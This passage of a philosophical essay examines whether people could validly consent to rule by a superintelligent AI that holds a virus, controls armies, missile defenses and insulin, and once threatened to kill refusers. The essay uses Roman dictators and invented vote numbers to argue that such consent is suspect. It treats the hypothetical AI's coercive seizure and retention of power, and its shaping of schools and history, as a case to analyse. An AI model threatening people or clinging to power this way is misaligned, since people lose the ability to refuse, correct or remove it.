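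If Opinio Juris is right, people could validly make a new agreement with the AI while it was still far more capable than they were, but only if its threat was over. The AI's silence would be poor evidence of that. Völkerrechtsblog's *How to end an illegal war* says that Russia's occupation and bombardment of Ukraine create a direct link between Russia's force and any treaty Ukraine signs. An AI that still holds the virus and commands the world's armies is in a similar position, even if it has not mentioned the virus for ten years.

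To withdraw, the AI would have to let inspectors destroy its virus samples and give armies back to people who could refuse its orders. It would also have to give up the means of making the virus again, which may be impossible if it remembers how. In that case, people might have to rely on vaccines or on rival systems that could stop it.

The terms of the new agreement would also be informative. If people accepted exactly what the AI had demanded in its ultimatum, the old threat would probably still be influencing them. If they obtained an expiry date and control of the system's electricity, it would be easier to believe that they had bargained freely.

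### What a free affirmation would need

Whichever model is right, people have to be free when they accept the arrangement. That requires three things.

The danger that drove them to accept must have passed. This requires only that refusing the AI no longer leads to catastrophe, perhaps because there is a good vaccine or because human inspectors can do the work. The world need not be perfectly safe, since people will always know how to make viruses. In case A, the danger includes the AI.

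People must also be able to refuse without being punished or abandoned. A secret ballot would protect a voter from being punished for her own vote, provided the AI could not see it as it sees everything else, but it would not stop the AI from cutting off medicine to every city that voted no. An innocent AI in case C has no duty to govern forever, but if it would leave the day after losing the vote, with nobody trained to replace it, people would have good reason to vote yes whatever they thought of its rule.

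Finally, the AI must be ready to step down if it loses. This may seem too strict, because people can sincerely want something they could not have refused. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, Locke describes a man carried asleep into a locked room with someone he longs to see. He wakes and is glad to stay, although he could not leave.

The man stays willingly, but he has not given anyone permission to lock the door. Similarly, people who vote yes may sincerely like being governed by the AI. But if the AI would have ignored a no vote, it was not asking for their permission, so its right to rule cannot rest on their vote.

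People would find it hard to know in advance whether a ruler would step down. The AI could promise to, but if nobody could enforce the promise, people would have to judge its character. The best evidence would be if it handed over power before the vote. Governments could run the laboratories and the police for a year while the AI only gave advice, and people could then decide whether to invite it back. By then they would also have learned whether they could manage without it.

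### A vote while the AI controls defense and supply

Suppose instead that the AI holds the vote in the fourth year while keeping control of the missile defenses, the power grid and the distribution of insulin. It promises to respect the result, and it wins with 78 per cent.

Suppose that, of every 100 voters, 45 prefer the AI's rule and 55 prefer self-government (these numbers are invented too). Of those 55, 33 vote yes because they fear what would happen to the insulin and the missile defenses if the AI lost. The AI then gets 78 yes votes, although a majority would rather govern themselves.

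The result would also have been 78 per cent if 78 voters had sincerely preferred the AI, so turnout and an honest count would not distinguish sincere support from fear. Pollsters could ask people why they voted yes, but those who feared the AI might also be afraid to tell a pollster.

The AI may never have intended to stop the insulin. In case C, where it had no part in the danger, the 33 voters may be mistaken about its intentions, and it has not coerced them. But they have still chosen its rule over a collapse they wrongly expected, not over self-government. In case A they have much better reason to be afraid, because the AI has already threatened to kill people who refused it.

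A vote would be more informative if the AI first gave up its power to take away the things people were afraid of losing. Governments could hold a two-year stock of insulin, and human crews could take over the missile defenses. If support then fell to 45 per cent, dependence would explain the first result. If it stayed near 78 per cent, the AI would have a much better claim to people's consent, provided they expected it to step down if it lost.

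### Powers that expire

People could more easily make a free decision later if they had not given the AI permanent power at the start. Some constitutions already bar amendments during an emergency. Brazil's does so during a state of siege, and Rasmussen quotes a Ukrainian legislator who says that Ukraine's cannot be changed under martial law. The same rule applied to the AI would let frightened people grant it emergency powers but not adopt a permanent constitution.

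A Roman dictator's term ended after at most six months, without a vote to remove him. People who later wanted a permanent ruler would have had to create one, as they would under the treaty model.

The limit failed once dictators had armies more loyal to them than to Rome. Sulla captured the city in 82 BC. An assembly then made him dictator with no end date and approved everything he had already done. Formally, this was both consent and affirmation, but Romans gave them while his soldiers controlled the city and he was having his enemies killed. He chose to resign a few years later, which shows that a ruler nobody can remove may still leave, but Romans could not have relied on him to do so.

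Julius Caesar's first dictatorship, in 49 BC, lasted eleven days. He later received much longer terms, including one of ten years, and became dictator for life early in 44 BC, shortly before a group of senators killed him that March. Rome was in civil war for much of this period, so each extension could look like a response to an emergency, and each had formal approval.

An AI could follow the same path. Its first mandate might last six months, the second two years because of an outbreak, and the third ten years because everyone had come to depend on it. An expiry date is useful only if somebody outside the AI's control, such as its chip supplier, can take the powers back on that date.

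At least one developer has taken a position on permanent power for AI. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, meant to shape how the model thinks and behaves (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*). In it, Anthropic writes that humanity does not have to get everything about the transition to powerful AI right, but does need to avoid irrecoverable mistakes. The company expects to let AIs do more on their own as trust in them grows. It considers giving them irrevocable, high-stakes power a much larger step that calls for extreme caution, and it wants to avoid this for now wherever possible.

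"Wherever possible" allows exceptions in an emergency, and the voters in the story might say they had no other choice. But they would have to show that the emergency required permanent rule as well as the AI's help. The constitution is one company's guidance for its own models, so it would not stop another developer's system from asking for permanent power. The constitution's argument is about avoiding mistakes, but permanence also matters for consent, because people can't freely affirm an arrangement they can no longer refuse.

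### Contentment that the rule itself produces

After fifty years, most of the people who voted in the emergency would be dead. Their grandchildren might be healthy, safe and content, and might find the idea of human government frightening. It would seem odd to tell them they live under an illegitimate ruler because of something that happened before they were born.

Their contentment may come from good government, but it may also come from the AI running the schools, choosing which history people read and quietly discouraging its critics. The philosopher Bernard Williams proposed a test in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005): people's acceptance of a justification for power does not count if the power itself produced that acceptance. A persuasive superintelligence could fail this test without threatening anyone.

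People who know they can never remove the AI may come to approve of it partly for that reason. In an experiment published in 2002, the psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert let photography students keep one of two prints they had made. Students who could not change their minds afterwards ended up liking their print more than students who could. A print is a small matter compared with a government, but permanent rule could have a similar effect.

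A defender of the AI can reply that ordinary states also produce their citizens' loyalty. A child born in Lyon never chose France. She goes to French schools, learns a French version of history and grows up thinking the republic is entitled to her taxes. If her loyalty counts for something, it seems unfair to dismiss the loyalty of people who grew up under the AI.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks loyalty is worthless unless it developed without the state's influence, since nobody grows up without that influence. But the woman from Lyon can read foreign newspapers, live in Belgium for a few years, and help vote out a government she dislikes. Some of her teachers probably disliked the government too. She has therefore had chances to lose her loyalty. Outsiders give much less weight to citizens' statements of loyalty when their state closes its borders and punishes criticism, and they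 should treat statements of loyalty to the AI the same way.

The comparison also doesn't show that later acceptance makes the agreement valid. The woman from Lyon may think well of France without ever having consented to its rule, so if France has authority over her, that authority probably comes from something else, such as fairness or the good the state does. Contentment under the AI could likewise be some evidence that it governs well. The evidence would be stronger if people could study the AI's records independently and compare life under its rule with life in countries that had stayed outside it.
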